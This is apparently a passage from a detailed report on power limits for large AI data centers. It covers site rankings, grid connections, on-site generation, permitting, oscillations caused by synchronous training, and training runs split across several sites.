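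Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling has to grow with power. The first 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 could support about 200 megawatts, so a gigawatt would take about 600. SpaceX has since added large arrays of fans. In August 2026, Epoch AI expected the site to have about 1,390 megawatts of cooling capacity after its next expansion, less than the 1,531 megawatts of IT power planned. Epoch AI thought mobile coolers could make up the difference.

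The choice of cooling system depends partly on climate and water supply. Amazon cools New Carlisle directly with outside air and needs no external cooling plant. SpaceX plans dry cooling for a campus in the Arizona desert, which avoids pumping scarce groundwater but usually uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. Cooling increases a site's cost, land use and power demand, but developers can keep adding equipment as the site grows.

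### The largest sites now running

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked these as the largest operating sites by IT power:

| Site and chip owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | First chips online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceX) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | October 2025 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | June 2025 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | September 2025 |
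| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | October 2025 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | October 2025 |

Colossus 2 overtook New Carlisle in this ranking only that month, and their order is uncertain because Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a total power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand, including 15.7 gigawatts for IT equipment. On average, the sites use about 60–80% of their capacity.

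None of the five sites had any chips running before June 2025. Colossus 2 grew fastest, reaching 239 megawatts less than eight months after land clearing began and 946 megawatts in less than 16. *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, an article by the property news site Bisnow, gives about 15 months for comparable projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Colossus 2 took about eight or nine months to go from 200 megawatts to a gigawatt, while the article repeats an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it could do so in three.

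New Carlisle took 16 months to reach 398 megawatts and 32 months to reach 1,037, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Microsoft started clearing land at Fairwater Wisconsin in July 2023 and opened the first building 33 months later.

Sites in China are much smaller. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has about 170 megawatts of IT power (Epoch AI, *AI data centers updates*) and 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). Part of the difference in capacity comes from the chips, since Horinger gets less than half as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2.

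### Sites under construction

Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Four of the largest are:

| Site | IT power now (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Planned computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 | 2,263 | 4,528,000 | May 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 0 | 2,064 | 5,240,000 | End of 2029 |
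| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,925 | 1,746,000 | March 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,531 | 1,824,000 | February 2027 |

OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico should reach 1,750 megawatts in 2028.

Hyperion is the clearest case of a site waiting for power. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* reports that the roofs of the first two buildings were complete by April 2026 and that three buildings were complete by September. Epoch AI normally assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished if cooling and power are ready, so the first two buildings could have opened in September 2026. Epoch AI instead expects the campus to start operating around the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy plans to finish two adjacent gas plants with a combined 1,508 megawatts. Unless Meta finds a temporary supply, waiting for electricity could delay the first buildings by up to 27 months.

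Epoch AI has already pushed back its estimates for Hyperion once. In September 2026, it expected the site to have 1,676 megawatts of IT power at the start of 2028. By late November, it expected 1,117 megawatts at the end of 2028 and the rest in 2029.

Plans for Fairwater Wisconsin have shrunk as well. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts of total power by late 2027. The current projection is 2,263 megawatts of IT power, or about 2.7 gigawatts in total, roughly half a year later. Microsoft has since redesigned the campus, so a power shortage may not be the reason.

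### Sites that companies have only announced

SpaceX has applied to build a campus in Cochise County, southeastern Arizona, that would be far larger than any site under construction. The 747-acre campus would draw 6 gigawatts when complete, almost two-thirds of the record demand on the system of Arizona Public Service, a utility with about 1.5 million customers (Occhino (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers*). After the usual overhead, 4.3 to 5 gigawatts would be left for computing, about four times the IT power of Colossus 2.

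*Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center* (Migoya, 2026) reports that Musk named SpaceX's Arizona project Colossus 3 in late November 2026 and that the county will hold a hearing on December 9. SpaceX expects to spend about $50 billion. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have each cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including the chips, and at that price the full Arizona campus would cost $160–190 billion. SpaceX's budget is much closer to the cost of the buildings alone, which Epoch AI estimates at about $12 billion per gigawatt. Either the $50 billion excludes most of the chips or it covers only part of the campus.

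Meta also plans to expand Hyperion well beyond what is under construction. ETCentric's *Meta Power Play Includes Data Centers of Up to 5 Gigawatts* reported that Mark Zuckerberg said the site could grow to 5 gigawatts over several years. In March 2026, Meta agreed to pay for seven more gas plants, making ten in all (Marshall (2026), *Meta plans 7 new gas plants to power massive Louisiana data center*). The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* reported that the ten plants would have a combined capacity of more than 7 gigawatts and that the campus was projected to cost over $200 billion. Both figures are consistent with 5 gigawatts of computing, but Epoch AI has a timetable for only the first 2,064 megawatts.

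In 2025, the developer Crusoe said that its 1.8-gigawatt Wyoming site, then under construction, could eventually grow to 10 gigawatts.

Much of the power in such announcements will probably never be used. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of the proposed data centers above 100 megawatts and that half of those will reach their planned capacity. It concludes that 25% of the planned power will be in use. That figure omits the power used by sites that are built but fall short of their planned capacity. If those sites reached half their planned capacity on average, the share would be about 37%.

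### Generating power on site

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection can install their own generators, usually gas turbines or gas engines. SpaceX powered Colossus 2 quickly with turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. By June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site's generating equipment could support about 900 megawatts of IT power, or more than a gigawatt with cooling.

The largest proposed data centers would generate all their own power, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). A year earlier, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation.

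The generators cost little compared with the chips. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). That is $2 billion per gigawatt of generation, or $2.4–2.8 billion per gigawatt of IT power after overhead. A complete site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt, so the generators make up 6–7% of the total. The generator price excludes fuel and maintenance.

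If a $38 billion site lasts five years, it loses about $630 million of its value each month it stands finished but unpowered. Four months without power would cost as much as the generators.

Anthropic avoided joining the back of the queue for generators by taking over orders that OnePWR, a Texas power company, had placed with Caterpillar about two years earlier but lacked the money to complete. If every large developer wants generators at once, paying more can change who gets them first, but the total supply grows only as fast as manufacturers can expand production.

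Supplying fuel becomes a problem at larger sites. A gas plant that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day for each gigawatt of electricity it generates. A 6-gigawatt campus would need about 1.2 billion cubic feet a day, which would require a large pipeline with its own permits and construction time.

Many developers therefore treat on-site power as a temporary supply until they can connect to the grid. Crusoe planned to move Abilene to the grid eventually. *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites a report by the radio station KJZZ that SpaceX may use gas turbines in Arizona until the local utility can supply the full 6 gigawatts. SpaceX has not confirmed this.

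### Building beside existing plants and cutting demand at peak hours

A data center next to a power plant needs little new transmission. If the plant has spare capacity, the developer also saves the time and cost of building a new one. But the most spare capacity Epoch AI found at a single gas plant was 800 megawatts, at Rock Springs, so this method alone supports only sites well under a gigawatt. These plants are idle most of the year because the grid needs them only at peak hours. During those hours, a data center that relies on one must reduce its demand or find other power.

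Larger sites have to expand the power plant that supplies them. SpaceX says the Apache Generating Station near its Arizona site would grow from about 1 gigawatt to more than 6. The permit application lists another $3.6 billion in grid upgrades, which SpaceX has promised to pay for. Over 6 gigawatts, that is $0.6 billion per gigawatt, far less than the generators cost. The time needed to expand a power plant sixfold is a bigger obstacle than the cost of the grid upgrades.

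Agreeing to cut demand at peak hours is the cheapest option. Utilities build the grid for a few hours of very high demand each year, and much of it has spare capacity the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues (2025), cited by Epoch AI, found that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new data centers if they reduced their demand for about 22 hours a year. Even if the chips stopped completely for those hours, they would lose only 0.25% of the year. A training run would save a checkpoint and resume later.

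Data centers with their own generators can avoid even that loss. SpaceX's first Colossus site runs on its own generators during peak hours and on grid power the rest of the time.

The 76 gigawatts is spread across the country, so it helps developers who can use many sites more than those who want one huge campus. At a single site, flexible demand lets the local grid serve more load without new power plants, but the lines to the site still need enough capacity.

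The rules for flexible customers remain unsettled. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large customers that had not brought new generation to match their demand. The commission found that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC has approved another arrangement for large customers in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central US. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* describes it as "non-firm" service, which the grid operator can interrupt. Such service may let a developer connect before all the grid upgrades are finished.

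### Permits and local opposition

Governments can stop a site that has funding and a power supply. In Arizona, the Cochise County planning commission is due to vote on Colossus 3 on December 9, although the state's attorney general has asked for a delay. Even if the county commission approves the plan, a state commission must accept the power contracts, and environmental, water and geological agencies must review the application.

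Air permits limit the size of on-site power plants. For a second SpaceX campus, at Starbase in Texas, the state has allowed 35 gas turbines with a combined output of 750 megawatts and up to 248 tons of nitrogen oxide emissions a year. A larger plant would need a new permit. However, companies do not always wait for permits. A Reuters investigation cited by Voltgrid News found that SpaceX lacked federal air permits for more than 50 turbines in Mississippi.

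Developers can sometimes avoid local restrictions by changing which local government has jurisdiction over a site. The nearby city of Brownsville released the land for the Texas campus at SpaceX's request, after the company offered $220 million for city water projects. Starbase, the city that grew up around SpaceX's launch site, then annexed the land, so Brownsville's 90-day moratorium on data centers, introduced in November, does not apply to the project.

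State restrictions are harder to avoid. Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor of Texas in January 2027, has promised to freeze data center approvals until lawmakers pass new protections. Texas has 15 of the sites in Epoch AI's database, more than any other state.

Public opinion suggests such restrictions will spread. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of US adults opposed AI data centers in their area. In the November elections, voters sided against data center development in 37 of 38 local contests with complete counts, according to Occhino. Ballot contests probably occur mostly where opposition is already strong, so those results do not mean nearly every town would refuse a data center.

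Local opposition could affect the largest sites most, because few locations suit a 5-gigawatt campus and a county's refusal can delay the project by years. A developer that can split the same capacity among ten 500-megawatt sites can replace one of them more easily.

### Whether power sets a ceiling

Some evidence suggests that power limits the size of a site. Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Epoch AI's projections also show a possible slowdown in growth. The record for IT power at a single site grew by a factor of 2.3 a year between mid-2024 and mid-2026. The expansions of New Carlisle and Colossus 2 would roughly continue this trend into early 2027, but the three record sites expected in 2028 would have only about half the power that the trend predicts. If the trend line is allowed to change slope, the record grows by a factor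 of 1.5 a year across the planned sites, doubling every 20 months.

Epoch AI considers this weak evidence. The historical trend rests on six records, two of which New Carlisle set by breaking its own record, and the dates of future sites are uncertain. The November revision delayed Hyperion, one of the five projected sites, by a year or more, which makes a slowdown somewhat more likely. But a company could still announce a site that opens in 2028 if it generated its own power as quickly as SpaceX did in Memphis.

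The stronger case is that supplying power is a matter of time and price, at least up to several gigawatts. Generators cost a small share of what developers already pay for chips. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt within two years, and a single US transmission corridor can carry several times what that site uses. Some industrial sites already use more than a gigawatt, including an aluminum smelter in Bahrain that uses 1.6 gigawatts.

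A site with 5 gigawatts of IT power, the most that the Arizona campus could have, would be four times as large as Colossus 2. A site will reach that size in mid-2028 if the power of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, or in early 2030 if it doubles every 20 months.

A site that uses more than roughly 6 gigawatts needs more than one major transmission corridor or a very large gas supply of its own. Engineers can build either, so this is not a physical limit, but both take years and need approval from many landowners and authorities. Epoch AI expects companies to choose single sites as long as they can find the power, and to connect several sites of up to a few gigawatts each once they want more than 10 gigawatts for one cluster.

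## Power swings caused by chips working in step

The chips in a synchronous job all change their power demand at the same moment, which can cause electrical problems even at a site with enough power plants and transmission lines. On a gigawatt site, one job could add and remove hundreds of megawatts of demand every few seconds.

### Why demand follows the training step

While a GPU multiplies matrices, it draws close to its maximum rated power. While it waits for an exchange of gradients or a checkpoint to finish, its power can fall almost to the idle level. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025; Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia) reports that these drops occur from about once a second to once every few tens of seconds. Developers can shorten the drops by overlapping communication with computation, but most jobs still pause noticeably at the end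 of each step.

In an ordinary data center, thousands of unrelated tasks peak at different times, so their power variations largely cancel. The total variation of n independent chips typically grows only with the square root of n. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) points out that the variations of chips in a synchronous job do not cancel this way. Their combined swing grows in proportion to n. If each chip's power varies by one kilowatt, 100,000 independent chips vary by about 0.3 megawatts in total, while 100,000 chips in step vary by 100 megawatts.

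Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 mentioned sudden changes in power use of tens of megawatts. The 16,384 GPUs in the largest Llama 3 run could draw only about 11.5 megawatts on their own, so a change of that size probably fits a whole job starting or stopping, including its servers and cooling, better than it fits the swing within a training step.

Today's largest sites could produce much larger swings. GPUs account for more than half of the power in a GB200 server. If one job used all 1,246 megawatts of IT power at Colossus 2, and the GPUs' half fell nearly to idle, demand would drop by up to about 600 megawatts. Malik (2026), *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, a Bloomberg report, includes a similar estimate. Shannon Miller, who heads the power company Mainspring Energy, said that half the demand of a gigawatt data center can come and go every few seconds. Drew Baglino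 of Heron Power Electronics said that a one-gigawatt facility may draw 1.5 gigawatts for a split second. Both companies sell equipment for managing power, and neither figure is a published measurement. Very short peaks may not reach the grid, because the power supplies in the racks usually absorb them.

Public measurements of whole sites are scarce. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reviewed 160 documents on how data centers behave on the grid and found that nearly all simulations of these power swings use artificial load profiles or ones derived from chip data. One of the few public measurements is a year-long record from the Virginia utility Dominion, in which data center demand rose and fell about every 2.5 seconds. Engineers at first mistook the pattern for an instability in the grid.

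### Sudden losses of load

Generators must produce as much power as customers use at every moment. When a large load disappears, the generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal value (60 hertz in North America). When the load returns, they slow down.

The largest recent power swing came from data centers disconnecting from the grid, not from training steps. On July 22, 2026, a routine fault on a power line in Virginia briefly lowered the voltage, and protective equipment at many data centers switched them to their own backup generators. As the first sites disconnected, the voltage rose for the others, which caused more of them to switch. PJM (2026) counted nearly 3.9 gigawatts of lost load, the most in its history. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, the grid's frequency reached 60.092 hertz.

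If the shift is proportional to the lost load, each gigawatt lost raised the frequency by about 0.024 hertz, and a 600-megawatt drop would raise it by about 0.015 hertz. The eastern US grid can absorb that, but smaller grids react more strongly. In four events in Ireland, faults cut data center demand by only 74 to 387 megawatts, and the frequency changed by up to 0.26 hertz per second.

Training jobs also cause drops in power demand when they crash. At the failure rates discussed earlier, a job on 100,000 GPUs stops every 18 to 50 minutes unless the other replicas can continue without the failed one. Each stop could cut demand by about 100 megawatts.

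### Resonance

Repeated swings can do damage even when each one is small enough for the grid to absorb. Generators and the lines between them have natural frequencies at which they oscillate after a disturbance. If demand rises and falls at one of these frequencies, each swing adds to the oscillation left by the previous one.

Choukse and colleagues recorded the power draw of a large training job on H100 racks and found that most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) notes that training steps of one to ten seconds correspond to 0.1 to 1 hertz, which covers the frequencies at which distant groups of generators swing against each other. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) attributes the faster variations within a step to stragglers, pipeline bubbles and waits for communication.

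| Frequency | What can resonate | Typical cause in a training job |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Groups of generators joined by long transmission lines | Steps longer than a second |
| 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or in neighboring plants | Steps shorter than a second |
| 7 to over 100 Hz | Shafts of large turbines, which twist back and forth | Variations within a step, at roughly 5 to 30 Hz |

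Longer steps don't avoid the problem entirely. In Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs, a step took 20 seconds, or 0.05 hertz. But demand that jumps between two levels also contains weaker oscillations at multiples of its basic frequency. If P is half the difference between the two levels and D the share of each cycle at high power, the oscillation at h times the basic frequency has the amplitude

A = 4P / (hπ) × |sin(hπD)|

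When power draw spends equal time at its high and low levels, the oscillation at three times the basic frequency is one-third as strong as the basic one. A 600-megawatt swing that repeats every 20 seconds would also push the grid at 0.15 hertz, with an amplitude of about 127 megawatts. In January 2019, a disturbance of about 200 megawatts from a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations across a wide area. They caused no serious disruption and stopped when operators took the unit out of service.

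Data centers can also cause oscillations through their electrical equipment. Dominion once observed an oscillation at almost 15 hertz that lasted about two hours. The facility's owner confirmed that the cause was the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies, the battery systems that protect servers from outages. Smoothing the power draw of training would not necessarily prevent this kind of fault.

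### How large a swing a weak grid can take

In *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026) simulated a small grid with 1,500 megawatts of demand, of which a data center used 150 on average. They switched the data center between two power levels at the grid's natural frequency and widened the swing by 10 megawatts in each direction about every 50 seconds. They repeated the test with weaker and stronger connections to the surrounding grid.

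With the weakest connection, the grid remained stable when demand swung by 70 megawatts in each direction. When the swings reached 80 megawatts, with demand alternating between 70 and 230 megawatts, the voltage oscillations grew until the simulation broke down. With either of the two somewhat stronger connections tested, the grid remained stable at swings of 80 megawatts. Conventional analysis would have classified the grid as safe even with the weakest connection, because its oscillations die away quickly after a single small disturbance.

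The result depended heavily on frequency and damping, the grid's ability to reduce oscillations. When the main generator's damping was cut to a tenth of its original value, the limit fell to about 41 megawatts. Moving the swings 10% below the natural frequency raised that limit to 75 megawatts, and moving them 10% above raised it to 136 megawatts. An operator might therefore gain some safety by changing the length of a training step, but would first need to know the local grid's natural frequencies, which change as power plants switch on and off.

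The model grid was deliberately weak, so its limits don't apply to gigawatt sites with strong connections. In a larger model with 14 generators, the tolerable swing ranged from 62 to 217 megawatts in each direction among the three most sensitive locations, so the right limit for one site can be far too high for another nearby.

### The limits utilities set

Some utilities limit how quickly a site's demand may rise or fall and how far it may vary over short periods. Choukse and colleagues say utilities also need limits by frequency, and give the example of a rule that at most 20% of the energy in a site's power variations may lie between 0.1 and 20 hertz.

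Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern US, allows power variations of up to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 hertz and 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 hertz, measured in steps of 0.1 hertz. If the 10 megawatts refer to the amplitude of an oscillation, a 600-megawatt swing in the lower range would exceed the limit 38-fold, and the operator would have to remove more than 97% of it. Because the limit is a fixed number of megawatts, operators have to smooth a larger share of the swing from a larger job.

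### Damage at existing sites

Bloomberg interviewed more than three dozen power experts, and almost all said the strain on data center equipment was evident. Malik's report names sources for only some of its specific claims.

| Reported problem | Source |
|---|---|
| Cracks in gas turbines at the Colossus site in Memphis | One unnamed person |
| Broken cranks on small gas engines that power data centers | Several unnamed people |
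| Some data centers running only about 80% of the time | One unnamed person involved in financing them |
| Cracked turbines at much smaller data centers in the UK | Andrew Cunningham, head of GeoPura |
| Smoothing batteries replaced within months or even weeks | Uptime Institute and unnamed people who work with operators |
| Power for a 2.67-gigawatt campus in West Texas in 2028 instead of 2027 | Chris James, head of the developer Joulent |

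SpaceX, which owns Colossus, did not respond to Bloomberg. GeoPura supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth power, so it benefits from concern about power swings. James said the Texas schedule includes extra engineering time to reach the 99.999% reliability Microsoft requires, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Broken equipment did not cause the delay.

The report shows that damage happens but gives no failure rates. The pattern is still plausible, because a 600-megawatt swing is small compared with all the generators on a continental grid but could be half the output of a power plant that serves a single campus. Developers who install their own turbines to avoid the wait for a grid connection therefore give up much of the grid's ability to absorb swings. The same unnamed person said the company installed batteries at Colossus to reduce the strain on the turbines.

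### NERC's alert and the first standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, issued a rare Level 3 alert on May 4, 2026. Its July *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (NERC, 2026) attributes the alert to sudden load reductions and "significant oscillations" that leave operators little or no time to react.

The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (NERC, 2026), mostly concerns sudden losses. It lists seven actions, including better computer models of data centers, tests before they open, and devices that record their behavior during faults. Power oscillations appear only in a footnote. Under the alert, grid planners should also ask data centers for their fastest expected change in demand, but in megawatts per minute, which is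 a poor measure of swings that last a second.

NERC addressed the alert to the companies that plan, own and operate the grid, although Malik describes it as requiring action from big data centers. The grid companies had to report on their progress by August 3 but face no penalty for not taking the recommended steps.

Binding rules are coming. In July, FERC ordered NERC to file standards for large computing loads by the end of the year (NERC, 2026). NERC's board adopted the first ones on October 26. The version that passed the final ballot covers loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM wants large data centers to stay connected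 through brief disturbances and would give existing sites a year to comply. It plans to develop limits on how fast demand may change at a later stage.

### Dummy computation

The quickest remedy is to give GPUs filler work when the real job leaves them idle. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, which checks each GPU's activity every millisecond and starts extra matrix multiplications when it drops. Firefly can hold a GPU at up to its full rated power, so it can remove nearly all of the power swing within each training step. It can also raise and lower power demand gradually at the start and end of a job.

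Firefly slowed the real job by less than 5%, wasted electricity and occupied many CPU cores. The slowdown may matter more than the electricity. At the rate calculated earlier, a one-gigawatt site loses about $7.6 billion in value a year, so a 5% slowdown would cost about $380 million a year.

The method also adds risk, because an error in the dummy work can crash the real job on the same GPU. Cloud companies often cannot install such software without their customers' help. The software cannot smooth the power swing when a loss of power or a failure stops the GPUs.

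### Power limits in the chip

Nvidia's GB200 GPUs have a similar function in hardware. The operator sets a minimum power level, how fast power may rise and fall, and how long the GPU stays at the minimum after its work ends. The function responds quickly and does not depend on the customer's software.

Choukse and colleagues simulated this on their recorded training job and found that a minimum of 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. For a job that averages one gigawatt, the extra energy would cost about $55 million a year at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, which is less than 1% of the site's yearly loss in value. The extra use would not require a larger power connection, since it fills the gaps between peaks. Slow ramps can also cause delays. In Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs, a mechanism that prevents sudden power swings added 45 seconds to the interruption after a failure.

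The hardware can't set the minimum power above 90% of the GPU's rating, and short peaks can reach 110%, so power can still vary by a fifth of the rating. A 100-megawatt job could not meet a 10-megawatt limit this way. Even without the short peaks, 600 megawatts of GPUs could swing by 60 megawatts, almost four times what Southern Company allows. Frequent use also wears out the smoothing function, and the chip has a counter that tracks the function's remaining life.

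### Batteries and capacitors

Energy storage can charge while the chips wait and discharge while they compute. It wastes little energy and can lower the site's peak demand. Choukse and colleagues recommend placing it in each rack, where it shields the equipment between the rack and the grid from power swings. If one unit fails, the power draw of the rest of the site stays smooth.

The storage needed for swings within a step is surprisingly small. If demand alternates between two levels that differ by ΔP, with equal time at each and a full cycle of length T, the storage must hold

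E = ΔP × T / 4

Smoothing a 600-megawatt swing that repeats every 20 seconds would take 0.83 megawatt-hours of storage for the whole site. If the job stopped and the utility required demand to fall evenly over ten minutes, the storage would have to absorb 50 megawatt-hours, 60 times as much. Choukse and colleagues therefore propose using storage for the repeated swings and chip or software controls for the rare ramps.

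Frequent cycling can also wear out the storage. At one cycle every 2.5 seconds, it charges and discharges about a million times a month, while lithium-ion batteries typically last for a few thousand full cycles. Shallow cycles wear them much less, but an undersized battery could fail within months or weeks, according to Uptime Institute. Capacitors tolerate far more cycles but need more space to store the same amount of energy.

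### Stabilizers on the grid

Grid companies can also make the grid less sensitive to power swings. Controls on generators can damp oscillations, new lines can strengthen a weak connection, and large batteries or flywheels where the site meets the grid can absorb part of the swing. These measures can help every customer in the area and require no changes to the chips, but they do not protect equipment inside the site.

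These remedies also have limits. The 14-generator grid that Krajacic and colleagues simulated already had damping controls and five voltage-regulating devices, yet one of its three most sensitive locations could tolerate swings of only 62 megawatts in each direction. Cheerla and Yogarathnam caution that most proposed remedies have been tested on computer models of data centers that nobody has checked against a real disturbance.

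Operators with several jobs can let their power swings cancel. When Krajacic and colleagues placed two equal data centers in the same area, the oscillation was about 3% of what one caused alone if they ran half a cycle apart, and roughly double if they ran in step. Splitting one synchronous job between neighboring sites therefore does not remove its swing, because the sites still run in step.

### Whether swings limit the size of a site

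Repeated power swings add cost and engineering time but do not limit how large a system can be. Developers can give every rack its own energy storage and every chip its own power controls, so the amount of equipment grows roughly in proportion to the job. Larger jobs have more trouble staying within limits on swings that are fixed in megawatts, and a weak grid or on-site generators can make this harder still. Experience at the Texas campus suggests that solving such problems in advance can take about a year.

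Losing a whole site at once is a more serious obstacle, because rack batteries and dummy work cannot help once the site has disconnected. The planned 6-gigawatt campus in Arizona is more than one and a half times the size of the July 2026 loss in PJM. Developers could divide a campus into blocks with separate connections and protection, and PJM's proposed rules would make disconnections less likely. But Ireland's grid operator already caps the total data center demand it will accept based on the risk of sudden losses, so this risk can directly limit size on a small grid.

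## Training in step across several sites

A developer that cannot get enough power at one site can spread a synchronous training run across several. Each site holds at least one full copy of the model, processes part of every batch and exchanges gradients with the others once per step. Tensor and expert parallelism stay inside each site.

NVIDIA's training software uses a hierarchical all-reduce to combine gradients across sites. The chips at each site first add up their gradients, so the links between sites carry about one set of gradients per site, however many chips the site has.

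The sites can differ in size. If a campus with 100,000 GPUs trains together with one that has 75,000, the smaller campus processes three-quarters as much of each batch as the larger one, and its gradients get proportionally less weight in the average, as Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros explain in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024).

### Distance and volume

Two delays determine how long an exchange takes. The signal needs about 5 microseconds for each kilometer of fiber. The data also takes time to send, which depends on the size of the model and the bandwidth of the link:

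exchange time ≈ 5 microseconds × kilometers of fiber + bits of gradients / bandwidth

Patel and colleagues calculated a round trip of 43 milliseconds between the US coasts and thought this delay would be a problem for standard synchronous training. Its effect depends on how long a training step takes. In Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs, a step took 20 seconds, so a 43-millisecond delay would have lengthened it by 0.2%. At the theoretical latency wall, steps last 4.3 milliseconds, which is too short for a training run to span a continent.

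The volume of data is the bigger problem for large models. A 10-gigabit-per-second business internet connection could send gradients for only 560 million parameters each second, so developers need dedicated fiber.

### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

In 2025, Epoch AI worked out what a synchronous training run on 10 gigawatts would require. Its design places data centers beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern US, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The data centers would run 3.7 million GPUs in total.

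The example model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The square-root rule for the critical batch size gives a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, each update can take at most 4.8 seconds.

At two bytes each, the gradients total 1.15 petabits. The sites send pieces around the ring in both directions, so each link carries about one set of gradients each way, and the signal travel time is only about that of one trip around the ring. With links of 6 petabits per second, sending the data takes about 190 milliseconds. The travel time adds 24 milliseconds, and the switches at all 23 sites together add less than 1 millisecond.

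The total of roughly 220 milliseconds is 4.5% of a step. This is within the 5% target, which corresponds to at most five extra days in a 100-day run. The total is a worst case because part of the exchange can overlap with the backward pass.

A link of 6 petabits per second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. The link would need about 120 pairs of fibers, each carrying 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second. Burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometer and the fiber another $6,700, for a total of $290 million. Switches add $120 million, bringing the network to $410 million. That is less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of the buildings. The GPU racks would cost another $150 billion.

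### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time and assumes that the chips stand idle during the exchange.

| Change to the design | Length of a step | Exchange | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 4.5% |
| Twice the delay from distance | 4.8 s | 0.24 s | 5% |
| One byte per gradient instead of two | 4.8 s | 0.12 s | 2.5% |
| Links of 1 petabit per second | 4.8 s | 1.18 s | 25% |
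| Ordinary model with 4 trillion parameters, all used for every token | 4.8 s | 0.03 s | 0.7% |
| Batch of 276 million tokens | 1.2 s | 0.22 s | 18% |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 0.27 s | 0.22 s | 79% |

Distance has little effect, even if the design underestimates it. In a test over about 1,000 kilometers, NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds, about twice the 10 milliseconds expected at 5 microseconds per kilometer each way. Cables rarely follow a straight line, and network equipment adds delay.

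Batch size matters most, because a smaller batch shortens every step but leaves the exchange unchanged. The largest batch used to train DeepSeek-V3 had 63 million tokens. The formula of Zhang and colleagues gives 276 million. The design's 1.1 billion comes from the work of Bergsma and colleagues, whose definition allows training to use twice the minimum number of tokens. The long steps therefore depend partly on extra training data, which the 5% does not include. A single site with as many GPUs would also need a very large batch, since 1.1 billion tokens is only about 300 per GPU.

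Bandwidth is the next limit, and developers can buy more of it. In 2024, Patel and colleagues considered 5 petabits per second soon realistic between campuses in one region, but only 1 petabit per second between regions. They expected distance to be the limit in the long run, because trenching and permits make up most of a cable's cost, and laying 1,000 fiber pairs costs only slightly more than laying 200.

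Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train across several sites than dense models. In a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion, the sites have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion, while the computing time of each step depends on the 4 trillion.

### What the design leaves out

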